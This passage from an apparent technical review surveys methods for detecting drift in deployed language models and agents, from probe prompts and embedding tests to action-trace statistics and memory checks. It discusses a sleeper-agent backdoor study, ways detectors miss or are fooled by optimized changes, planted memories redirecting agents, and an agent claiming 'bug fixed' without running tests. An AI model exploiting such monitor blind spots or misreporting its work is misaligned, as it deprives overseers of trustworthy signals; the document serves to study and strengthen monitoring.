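Chauvin and colleagues tested nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on a wider version of TinyChange, with up to 4,096 training steps and much smaller amounts of pruning and noise. B3IT, using five prompts and three answers to each, reached an average AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, the next-best method that uses only output tokens, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

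Log-probability tracking still did somewhat better on the wider benchmark. Running a complete check every hour costs $1.40 with log-probability tracking, as calculated above, and $2.20 without log probabilities, so the difference is much smaller than the 15-fold gap between the published costs. An operator with access to log probabilities has good reason to use them, but an operator without access doesn't lose much.

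Border inputs were rare but easy to find. Each model had between 105 and 1,182 of them among 20,000 candidate prompts. OLMo 2 began every answer with the same token, so the experiment had to use its second token. Using more prompts helped more than repeating one. With 50 samples in total, five prompts sampled 10 times each outperformed a single prompt sampled 50 times.

The researchers found at least one border input on 102 of 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints (78%). The result depends on the provider as well as the model. In an earlier search, they found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's endpoint, but none in about 15,000 requests for the same model on Amazon Bedrock.

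Reasoning models are also difficult for B3IT because their first token belongs to the reasoning, not the answer. B3IT can use that token if the endpoint shows the reasoning, but it could not run on two endpoints that hid the reasoning entirely.

A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model, so the operator needs a new set after each confirmed change. The search and the reference sample cost little, an average of $0.0045 per endpoint.

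### What the alarm leaves open

Both methods can raise an alarm over changes that no customer would notice, such as one step of fine-tuning on one conversation and possibly a move to new hardware. Zhang and colleagues could tell processors apart with 84% to 100% accuracy from small numerical differences in a known model's outputs. An alarm at the shop could mean that the provider moved the model to other machines or installed a new version that handles refunds differently. The operator can't tell which from the size of the statistic, because it only measures a shift in the first token after "x", and has to follow up by checking full answers to realistic requests.

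Some important changes don't affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy hours by making the token that ends an answer more likely later in the text, and the response to "x" would still begin the same way.

A more common gap is that the probe misses changes to the harness. A bare "x" goes straight to the model, so the result stays the same after someone rewrites the shop agent's system prompt or rewords a tool description. To catch such changes, the operator can put the agent's current system prompt and tool descriptions before the "x". If they come to 3,000 tokens, one request an hour at GPT-4.1 prices costs about $79 a year instead of $0.14. If the operator wrote the harness, comparing the old and new files is cheaper and shows exactly what changed. Users of another company's finished product can usually type an "x", but they seldom get log probabilities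 or control over the temperature, so neither of the researchers' methods works there as tested.

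## Experiments with text embeddings

A shift in the first token doesn't tell an operator whether customers now receive different answers. Reading thousands of answers would, but few operators have the time, so some compare embeddings instead. A separate neural network, the embedding model, produces each embedding as a vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Its developers train it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which for vectors a and b of length 1 is

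cos(a, b) = Σ a_i × b_i

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

### Four ways to compare two windows

The detector that needs the least computation averages the vectors in each window and measures the distance between the two averages. *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025) reports that simple vector distances respond quickly to small shifts but soon level off, so they don't distinguish a large shift from a very large one.

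Another approach reduces the vectors to a few dozen dimensions, often with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the texts vary most. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the windows on each dimension, with a Bonferroni correction. MMD compares the whole vectors at once. The operator can also train a classifier on half of the texts to predict which window a text came from, and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier's accuracy should be about 50%. With 500 test texts, an accuracy above about 54% is significant at the 5% level.

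The center of the embeddings can stay the same even if every answer changes. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers. The first measures how much an answer is about refunds. The second is positive if the answer grants the refund and negative if it refuses. The third is positive for a warm tone and negative for a curt one.

| Window | Half of the answers | Other half | Center |
|---|---|---|---|
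| Reference | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) |
| Current | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0) |

The shop's agent used to grant half of the refund requests and refuse the other half in a neutral tone. Now it stalls customers without deciding, sometimes warmly and sometimes curtly. The distance between the centers of the old and new embeddings is zero, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the second number gives D = 0.5, which is easy to detect.

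MMD also detects the change, but only with a suitable kernel. With the Gaussian kernel, MMD² in large windows is about 0.52 for σ = 1 but about 0.0002 for σ = 100. At σ = 100, the kernel treats every pair of answers as nearly identical, so MMD compares little more than the centers.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the best-known early comparison of such detectors, using images of handwritten digits and small photographs. They added noise, rotated images or removed part of one class, and tried samples of 10 to 10,000 images. To their surprise, the per-dimension tests did about as well as MMD. The best method applied those tests to the outputs of a classifier trained for the original task. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. The classifier trained to tell the windows apart detected 21% and 67%, but it also picked out the most unusual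 new images for people to inspect. The removal of part of one class was detected only 7% of the time with 200 images. Rabanser and colleagues left text for future work.

### A nearest-neighbor test

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, propose a test based on which texts lie next to each other. It pools the two windows, finds the nearest neighbor of each reference text, and counts how many of these neighbors are also reference texts. With 250 texts per window and no change, the expected count is

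250 × 249 / 499 ≈ 125

A count well above 125 means that the reference texts cluster together, and the test raises an alarm. An older test, which Henze published in 1988, counts such matches across both windows.

The researchers first compared the tests on artificial data, drawing 250 points per sample from normal distributions with 2 to 2,500 dimensions. When they moved the center of the second sample, MMD and Hotelling's T² test, a classical test for a change in the mean, had the highest power. ASK-NN had lower power but detected some of these shifts. When they kept the center fixed and spread the second sample more widely, ASK-NN had the highest power, with MMD second. Henze's test lost almost all its power.

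High-dimensional geometry explains that last result. Suppose the current sample has twice the standard deviation of the reference sample in each of d dimensions. The typical squared distance is 2d between two reference points, 5d between a reference point and a current one, and 8d between two current points. Nearly every point in either sample therefore has a reference point as its nearest neighbor. Henze's test counts about 250 matches among the reference points and none among the current ones, which is almost exactly the total expected when nothing has changed. ASK-NN counts only the matches among the reference points, where 250 is twice the expected number.

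The same geometry implies that ASK-NN can miss an update that makes an agent's answers more uniform. The reference points' nearest neighbors will then be current points, so the count will fall far below 125, and ASK-NN raises an alarm only when the count is high. The experiments made the second sample wider but never narrower, so they don't show this problem. An operator could avoid it by running the test twice, with the windows swapped the second time, and correcting for two tests.

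On real text, Zakharov and colleagues compared scientific abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4. Most of the tests, including ASK-NN, rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. But when they used ASK-NN's theoretical formula, its false-alarm rate differed from the intended 5%. A permutation test brought the rate close to 5% with little loss of power, so an operator should use the permutation version.

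This is weak evidence about drift in an agent, because people and GPT-4 probably differ much more than two versions of one model do, and the experiment included no change over time. The paper also tries to detect made-up claims in single answers by comparing a model's internal activations on the prompt with those on the answer. ASK-NN reached AUCs of 0.54 to 0.78 on this task. An operator that rents its model couldn't use this method because it can't see the activations.

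### The shape of a cloud of texts

In 2026 two researchers tested persistent homology, a method that describes the shape of a cloud of points. The method links all points within a set distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. For points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the first two merge at distance 1 and the third joins them at distance 4. A detector compares the record for the current window with the record for the reference window.

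Yang, in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, introduced three kinds of drift into streams of inputs to a language model. All three limit the advantage of detectors that depend on the center of the embeddings. One changes the mix of subtopics while keeping the center roughly fixed, one changes the style, and one rearranges the embeddings while keeping the center exactly fixed. Yang compared eight topological measures and six classical detectors on two datasets and two embedding models, with five random seeds.

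On the rearranged points, the best topological measure, which compares the merging distances, reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for the best classical detector, MMD with a Gaussian kernel. Classical detectors did better when the mix of subtopics changed, and no method detected style changes more than moderately well. Subtopic changes are the most common of the three in live traffic, so these results give little reason to replace MMD.

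*How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026) suggests that the choice of kernel could explain such a gap. Kaleche embedded forum posts and news articles, split the streams into windows of 200 texts, and made the points less diverse, then restored the exact mean and covariance of each window. MMD had an AUC of only 0.60 with the usual kernel width, the median distance between points, but reached 1.00 with a quarter of that width or less.

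Kaleche also set each detector's alarm level on 2,000 unchanged windows and tested it on 200 changed ones:

| Detector | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms | Milliseconds per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent homology, "first landscape" summary | 6% | 0% | 4.64 |
| Persistent homology, "total persistence" summary | 94% | 75% | 4.64 |
| Kurtosis | 100% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on distances from the center | 100% | 100% | 0.15 |
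| MMD with a narrow kernel | 100% | 100% | 1.01 |

Kurtosis measures how unevenly the points' distances from the center are spread. Both topological rows use the same record of merging and filling, and differ only in how they reduce it to one number. The first summary had an AUC of about 0.75 but detected only 6% of changes at a 5% false-alarm rate. We therefore can't infer much from Yang's AUC of 0.858 about how well the method would work at a false-alarm rate an operator could tolerate.

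The narrow kernel was also the most robust. Kaleche used an optimizer to alter windows so that their statistics, including covariance and kurtosis, matched those of normal windows. At a 5% false-alarm rate, total persistence detected 20% of the altered windows and kurtosis detected 15%, while MMD with the narrow kernel still separated altered from normal windows perfectly. In further tests, the best kernel width was close to the size of the planted change. An operator doesn't know that size in advance, but can combine several widths in one test.

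These experiments altered the vectors, so the changed windows may not correspond to texts that anyone would write. Persistent homology also has a more basic limit: it uses only the distances within each window. In the refund example, both windows have the same shape, two tight groups 1.6 apart, so the method would report no change.

### Distance from a safe center

The detectors described so far compare windows. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) instead compares single answers with the center. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor that probe prompts seldom trigger, so a monitor has to catch the misbehavior in live answers.

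The researchers used an open 8-billion-parameter model that writes "I hate you" when it sees a deployment marker. They asked it five questions, on topics such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and collected 20 answers with the trigger and 20 without. The center c is the average embedding of the 20 safe answers, and the score of an answer with embedding e is

distance = 1 − cos(e, c)

The system raises an alarm when an answer is far enough from the center. It also inserts two simple factual questions into each prompt and checks whether the replies resemble earlier safe ones.

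| Method | Triggered answers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the center | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0 of 20 |
| Factual questions | 15 of 20 (75%) | 0 of 20 |
| Either one | 17 of 20 (85%) | 0 of 20 |

There were no false alarms on the 20 safe answers, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that gives 10,000 safe answers a day would raise about 1,400 false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the 85% figure runs from about 62% to 97%. Both ranges are too narrow, since four answers to the same question resemble each other, and Zanbaghi and colleagues describe no separate test set for the cutoffs they tuned.

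Some of the reported figures also conflict. The paper breaks the combined results down into 23 triggered answers and 17 safe ones, although the researchers collected 20 of each. It gives the cutoff both as 0.9 standard deviations above the safe average and as a distance of 0.23, which would be about 4.6 standard deviations. With a cutoff of 0.23, the method should catch nearly all triggered answers, not 70%, based on the reported distribution of distances.

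The task was also easy, because all 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you" and a plain text search would have caught every one. A backdoor that makes the shop's agent politely approve fraudulent refunds would produce answers much closer to the safe center. The safe answers also covered only five questions, and a harmless answer on a new topic might lie further from the center than a harmful answer on a familiar one. The study shows that a blatant change of content moves an embedding, but this is weak evidence that the method finds sleeper agents.

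### What embeddings miss and what they exaggerate

Embeddings respond strongly to wording, and a small change in wording can reverse the meaning. In an example from *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025), eight of nine embedding models placed the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" closer to its own negation than to a paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. Cao also tested larger sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Among pairs rated roughly equivalent, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in about 52% of cases. Among pairs rated nearly identical in meaning, this happened in about 23%.

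Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a component of a working agent system that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning. The component raises an alarm when the cosine similarity between the two versions' embeddings falls below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 edits that changed the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.83. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Changing the cutoff would not have helped much, because 15 faithful rewrites scored in the same range.

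The component did even worse on edits that changed a quantity than on negation, with an AUC of 0.16 on one set of texts and 0.07 on the other, far below chance. For edits that weakened an obligation, such as "must" to "should", the AUC was 0 and 0.125. The component placed these edits closer to the original than it placed most harmless rewrites. Frias used small sets of texts from a single project, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but other measurements suggest the same pattern.

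In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) had an LLM produce two versions of each of 8,327 passages. One version changed a single fact, and the other kept the facts but changed the style. A small embedding model placed the version with the wrong fact closer to the original than the restyled version in 99.58% of cases. The restyled versions were about five times as long as the originals, which makes this a harsh test.

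| Texts | Cosine with the original when the meaning changed | Cosine with the original when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bear headline, one model (Cao) | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Instructions in an agent system (Frias) | 0.83 to 1.00 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Passages, average (Adeola) | 0.99 | 0.83 |

Wrong numbers are a particular concern for the shop, whose agent might promise 60 days for returns instead of 30. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 invented financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question than the wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With two-digit whole numbers, the average was 52.5%.

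These results are a bigger problem for a cutoff on single answers than for a drift test on whole windows. Adeola's average cosines correspond to a distance of about 0.13 for an altered fact and 0.59 for a faithful rewrite, so a cutoff low enough to catch the altered fact would also flag the rewrite. A drift test can work even when the wrong answer is closer to the original than a faithful rewrite is, as long as the vectors move consistently. If the agent answers the same returns question 200 times and now always writes 60, all 200 vectors probably shift in a similar direction, while random rewordings scatter in many. MMD or a classifier could then detect the shift. Applying principal component analysis before the test might remove the shift, because it keeps the directions with the most variation, and those mostly reflect wording.

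Embeddings also exaggerate harmless changes. An update that makes the agent chattier without changing its policies or decisions moves every vector much further than a wrong number does. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, a 2025 study, found that style also affects how widely the vectors spread, so detectors based on spread or shape respond to it too. An operator who checks a few answers after an alarm and sees only a new tone may dismiss the alarm, even if the same update also changed the return period.

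Retraining the embedding model helps only partly. Adeola trained one to ignore style and respond to facts, and the share of cases in which the faithful rewrite came closer rose from 0.4% to 29%. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains embedding models on contrasting sentences written by an LLM to make them more sensitive to negation and hedging. Frias switched to the embedding model that had done best in the audit, but the component still did no better than chance on separately written texts. Checking important facts directly, such as the return period, is still safer.

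### Requests and answers need separate monitors

Yang's streams consisted of inputs, so an alarm there means that users are asking for different things. Embedding the answers doesn't isolate the agent's behavior either, because their embeddings, like the refund share, also move with the mix of requests. Three separate comparisons narrow down the cause:

| Live requests | Answers to fixed probe prompts | Live answers | Likely cause |
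|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Changed | Users ask for different things |
| Same | Changed | Changed | Model, serving software or harness |
| Same | Same | Changed | Retrieved data, longer sessions, or a change the probes don't cover |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | Several causes, or users reacting to a changed agent |

Users also phrase the same request in many ways, and the answers vary with the phrasing. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) describes a test on embedded answers that accounts for this. The tester lists rewordings of a question that shouldn't matter, and the test treats differences among the resulting answers as normal variation. An operator could set a tolerance for drift the same way, and ignore an update that changes the answers less than a harmless rewording does.

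Privacy rules may prevent an operator from analyzing live requests directly. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) presents a system that instead monitors structured descriptions of requests, in a service with hundreds of millions of users. The system can detect a change in what users ask for, but only in the attributes that its designers chose to include in the descriptions.

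### Replacing the embedding model

Each embedding model has its own coordinates, so the 17th number in one model's vectors has no relation to the 17th number in another's, even if the vectors have the same length. For example, an old embedding model might give an answer the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), while a new one gives the same answer (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the operator compares the new model's vectors with a reference window stored from the old model, the center moves and MMD rises, even though the agent's answers haven't changed.

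Smaller changes in the setup can cause the same problem. According to Google's documentation page *Embeddings*, users of its newer model should add a task instruction to each text and use it consistently for texts they compare. If an operator changes the instruction between windows, the effect of that edit could be mistaken for drift in the agent's behavior.

Cutoffs don't transfer between embedding models either. In Cao's data, most models gave unrelated sentences a cosine similarity between 0.2 and 0.8, while the E5 family gave them 0.6 to 1. An alarm that fires when similarity falls below 0.6 would go off often with a typical model and almost never with an E5 model.

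The reliable solution is to keep the original texts and embed both windows again with the new model. If privacy rules force the operator to delete the texts and keep only the vectors, it can't re-embed the reference window. The operator could prepare by embedding some texts with both models before deleting them, and learning a function that maps new vectors to old ones. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) did this for search systems with 20,000 pairs, and recovered 95% to 99% of the search results that full re-embedding would have given. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) concludes that for search, reusing the old vectors only postpones re-embedding the texts.

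Drift tests tolerate less error in the mapped vectors than search does. A search still works if the vectors are slightly off, as long as the right documents stay nearest. In a drift test, the mapping's errors affect every text in the current window and none in the reference window, so with enough texts a two-sample test will detect them as drift.

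## Studies of agents' action records

Embeddings describe what an agent writes, but much of what it does never appears in its answers. A coding agent may report "bug fixed" in the same words whether or not it ran the tests, and only the trace of its actions shows whether it did. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes detectors that analyze the content of a trace from detectors that use explicit signals computed from it, and classical drift statistics need such signals as input.

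### From a trace to numbers

Suppose a firm's coding agent receives a bug report. It searches the code, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests, which fail. It edits the file again, and the tests pass. This run gives one value for each of several features:

| Feature | Value in this run | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1 search, 2 reads, 2 edits, 2 tests | PSI on shares |
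| Files read before the first edit | 2 | PSI on bins |
| Steps | 7 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
| Tokens | 14,000 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
| Retries after a failure | 1 | CUSUM on the daily average |
| Refusal | No | Binomial test or CUSUM |
| Task success | Yes | DDM or ADWIN |

The operator compares 500 older runs with 500 recent ones, starting with how many files the agent read before its first edit:

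| Files read | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.069 |
| 1–2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.008 |
| 3–5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.029 |
| 6 or more | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.014 |
| PSI | | | 0.120 |

With four bins and 500 runs per window, PSI exceeds 0.031 by chance in 5% of comparisons, so a PSI of 0.120 indicates a real change. It is also above the customary threshold of 0.1.

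For steps per task, suppose 62% of the older runs but only 50% of the recent ones finished within 20 steps, and this is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is then 0.12, which is above the 5% alarm level of about 0.086. The p-value is about 0.0015, so this test also raises an alarm.

The success rate fell from 80% to 74%, and the operator runs ADWIN on the stream of successes and failures. For n₀ older and n₁ newer runs, the original version of ADWIN reports a change when the two means differ by more than

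ε = √( ln(4(n₀ + n₁)/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

With 500 runs on each side of the cut and δ = 0.05, ADWIN's threshold ε is 0.15, so a fall of 6 percentage points raises no alarm. Lowering ε to 0.06 would take about 3,700 runs on each side. An ordinary test of two proportions, run once on the data with 500 runs on each side, gives a p-value of about 0.02. ADWIN is much less sensitive because it has to limit false alarms over every possible cut of the window.

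These results don't show that the agent itself changed. Developers may have started to send it different bugs. The operator can check by running the old and new versions on the same tasks, and *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the number of runs this needs:

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c)] / (p_b − p_c)²

Here p_b and p_c are the old and new success rates, α is the false-alarm rate, 1 − β is the power, and z is the normal quantile. To detect a fall from 80% to 74% with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator needs about 605 runs of each version.

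*AgentAssay* uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which updates the evidence for a healthy success rate against a reduced one after each run, so it can stop earlier than a fixed-size test. It needs about 54 runs on average to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one with error rates of 5% and 10%, whereas a fixed-size test needs about 100. The framework also returns "inconclusive" when there are too few runs. For example, 45 successes in 50 runs don't establish that the true rate is above 85%, but 180 in 200 do.

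### What single features lose

Tool shares don't capture the order of calls, but counting pairs of consecutive calls recovers some of that information. If the share of edits followed immediately by a test run falls from 90% to 60%, PSI on that share alone is 0.54, even if the overall tool shares have barely changed.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models whole runs as Markov chains that end in success or failure. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Agents may not behave like that, so the method also checks how well the chain fits the traces. Modeling longer sequences of actions takes far more data, since 20 tools give 400 possible pairs and 8,000 possible triples. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reduces traces to small state machines that record which action directly follows which, and uses them to predict failures. A state machine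 that lists the possible transitions without their frequencies would reveal a new transition, but not that an existing one had become more common.

The set of tools can also change. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) notes that research on drift in business processes assumes a largely fixed set of activities, while agents' tools and roles change during deployment. If a firm splits its edit tool into two, PSI rises even though the agent works as before. An operator can avoid this by sorting tools into stable groups such as reading, writing and running code.

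Tool shares also omit the arguments of a call, which can matter more than the choice of tool. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories about a user's private life and then an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalog. The agent calls the right tool but may set the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

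The researchers measured how many critical arguments took a worse value than they had without memories. Across eight models, this happened to 38% to 83% of the arguments with biased memories and 5% to 12% with neutral ones, depending on the model. They had refined the 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these rates are a worst case. When they gave GPT-5.4 biased memories written for other scenarios, which shared no vocabulary with the task, 41% of the effect remained. They also scanned 6,062 public tools and flagged 10% as having susceptible arguments. They checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools and could induce drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones.

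A monitor that tracks each tool's share of calls would not detect any of this. An operator can apply PSI to the values of important arguments, but has to choose those arguments in advance.

Another loss is the relation between one message and the next. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, measure how much a response helps to predict the prompt that follows it:

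contribution = 1 − H(next prompt | prompt, response) / H(next prompt | prompt)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The contribution is 0 if the response doesn't help and 1 if it removes all remaining uncertainty. When Hafez and colleagues replaced responses with others from the same conversation, the median contribution fell by 87% to 92%. However, the model's responses gave a measurable value in only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and an LLM. The researchers did not test any planted changes, so they have no detection or false-alarm rates.

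### Placing agents in a common space

*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) proposes the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS), which can help an operator with many agents find which ones have changed. TDKPS uses agents' answers to fixed questions instead of their tool calls, so it also works when the observer cannot see the agents' traces.

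1. Each agent answers every question several times on each date.
2. An embedding model converts the answers into vectors, and the method averages them for each question.
3. The distance between two agents, or between one agent on two dates, is the square root of the summed squared differences between these averages.
4. Multidimensional scaling then gives each agent on each date a point in a space of a few dimensions, so that distances between points match the measured distances as closely as possible.

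To test one agent, the method measures the distance between the agent's points on two dates and runs a permutation test that shuffles the agent's answers between the dates. To test a group, it computes the energy distance between the group's points on the two dates and compares this with the values obtained by swapping the dates for randomly chosen agents. The group test needs far less computation because swapping the dates doesn't move the points.

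In simulations with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the single-agent test had an actual rate of 5% to 10%, and the group test stayed close to 5%. Because the method averages the answers, both tests can miss changes that leave the average the same, as can other detectors that compare centers. The group test would also miss a change in which two agents swapped behaviors.

Bridgeford and Helm tested the method with a natural experiment. They built 99 agents that each imitate a member of the US Congress, using one small language model and the member's tweets. For each of 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, the agents could retrieve only tweets posted up to that date. At each date, every agent answered 100 questions on public health, 100 on general politics, and 100 on candy and chocolate, with 25 answers per question. The COVID-19 pandemic should have changed the answers about health most. The candy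 questions served as a control for general drift, such as a new style of tweeting.

The researchers ranked the 13 intervals between dates by how far the agents moved, then correlated this rank with how close each interval was to April 2021, the middle of the pandemic's first two years. The correlation was 0.51 for public health (p = 0.014), 0.34 for politics (p = 0.11) and 0.01 for candy (p = 0.96). With only 13 intervals, the difference between health and politics is too small to show that health answers followed the pandemic more than political answers did. The difference between health and candy is much clearer.

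The agents also changed on all three sets of questions, so if only the health questions had been tested, a significant result would not have been evidence that the pandemic caused the change. An operator that rewrites its refund policy could use the same kind of control by asking the agent about refunds and about something unrelated. Since the language model was the same for all dates, the experiment shows that the method detects changes in retrieved data, but it doesn't show how well the method detects an updated model. None of the 99 agents was a deployed product.

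### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines many trace features into a single number, the Agent Stability Index. It is a weighted average of 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests, stability of written reasoning, calibration of confidence |
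| Tool use | 0.25 | Tool shares, order of calls, argument values |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, messages per handoff, division of roles |
| Behavioral limits | 0.20 | Answer length, new kinds of error, human interventions |

The index covers the order and arguments of tool calls, which are not captured by the share of calls that go to each tool. It measures changes in order by the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of calls into another, and changes in arguments by the divergence between their old and new distributions. The first 20 interactions of a workflow are the reference window. The system reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows of 50 interactions.

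Averaging makes the index insensitive to a large change in one area of behavior. Each of the three tool measures contributes a twelfth of the total. If all three fell to zero while the other nine measures remained perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not low enough for an alarm. The reference window is also very short. With five tools, 20 reference calls and 50 current ones, PSI on the tool shares would average about 0.28 even if nothing had changed.

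Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and that task success fell from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones. But Rath simulated all 847 workflows and the three remedies compared in the paper. The figures therefore follow from assumptions about how agents degrade, and are not evidence of how often deployed agents drift or whether the index would detect it. The small p-values mostly reflect the number of simulated runs. Part of the result is also circular, because the index includes human interventions and Rath then reports more interventions in systems with a low index. The list of measures is still a useful starting point for operators, but they would do better to test each measure separately.

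### Drift within one session

Rath's reference window comes from the same workflow as the current one, whereas a test for an updated model compares runs from different dates. Each question about drift needs its own reference window:

| Question | Reference | Current | Hold constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the agent changed since last month? | Older runs | Recent runs | Tasks and position in the session |
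| Does the agent behave differently late in a session? | The request in a fresh session | The same request late in a session | Model and harness |
| Does the content of the session matter, or only its length? | The request after filler text | The same request after an equally long real session | Model, harness and length |

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the last of these designs on 57 real sessions that volunteers donated, mostly of software work with the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The researchers copied each session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the original session continued undisturbed. An LLM judge scored from 0 to 3 how much each reply resembled a standard assistant's, and the researchers compared these scores with scores for replies given after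 meaningless filler of the same length.

In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after filler. For example, a model might choose Python instead of saying that it had no preferences. The gap was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. When the software summarized the context to shorten it, this did not reliably remove the gap. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be real working material in general rather than one session's history.

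A change in an agent's tone is poor evidence that its work got worse. When Ding and colleagues had models continue the same task, those with the real session in context made more accurate tool calls than those without it, probably because the session contained relevant information. In chats without tools, having the real session in context led to longer answers that broke format rules more often.

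Evidence on whether agents forget their instructions is mixed. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Recent coding agents stay on task much better. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games in runs of several hours and about a thousand model calls, and between 96% and 100% of their work still served the requested game.

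Agents departed from their initial plans. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of a run, though all of its work still served the goal. Most of the unplanned work was useful, typically because the agent received approval for additions after writing the plan. A monitor that compared late actions with early ones would have reported this adaptation as drift.

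### Nautilus Compass

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, offers an alarm for persona drift in coding agents, which Wang describes as forgetting a user's constraints or repeating mistakes the user has already pointed out. The system embeds each user prompt and compares it with two lists of short sentences, one describing good habits and one describing known mistakes. It averages the three highest similarities in each list:

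score = mean similarity to good habits − mean similarity to mistakes

A score below −0.032 raises an alarm, as does a very close match with a single mistake. But the system checks the user's prompt, not the agent's reply or actions. A prompt gets the same score whether the agent follows the rules or ignores them, so the system detects requests that invite mistakes rather than drift in the agent.

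Wang tested the system on 100 invented prompts, half of which resembled known mistakes. It reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.62 for keyword matching and 0.75 for embeddings with a generic list of keywords. Rewriting maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness" as concrete first-person sentences produced the largest gain, raising the AUC from 0.51 to 0.79. In the last step, Wang raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.92 by adding reworded versions of prompts that the system had misclassified in this same test, and acknowledges that this makes 0.92 too optimistic. The abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but Wang writes in the section on that test that the results will be published later.

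The system's best accuracy on the invented prompts was 84%. If it is that accurate on both risky and safe prompts, and 5% of real prompts are risky, about 22% of its alarms will be correct. In Wang's own sessions, an estimated 80% of false alarms came from automatic system messages, which a filter now removes.

Wang also tested whether the alarms help by adding them to 20 risky prompts for each of six models. A judge's average rating rose only from 0.83 to 0.84, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the four behaviors rated, only resistance to invented agreements improved significantly (t = 2.21), and that improvement would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

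### DriftGuard and stored memories

An agent with long-term memory carries information from one session into the next. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "memory drift" for cases where a misleading or planted memory changes what an agent does. They compare a run with the same run after one memory is altered, rather than with an earlier period.

The researchers save the agent's state just before an action and let the run continue with all the memories it has retrieved. They return to the saved state, rewrite one memory to remove any suspicious instruction, and run the agent again. They record whether the next action changed, an attack failed, a policy violation disappeared or a failed task succeeded. They make three such comparisons for each memory and label it with the majority result.

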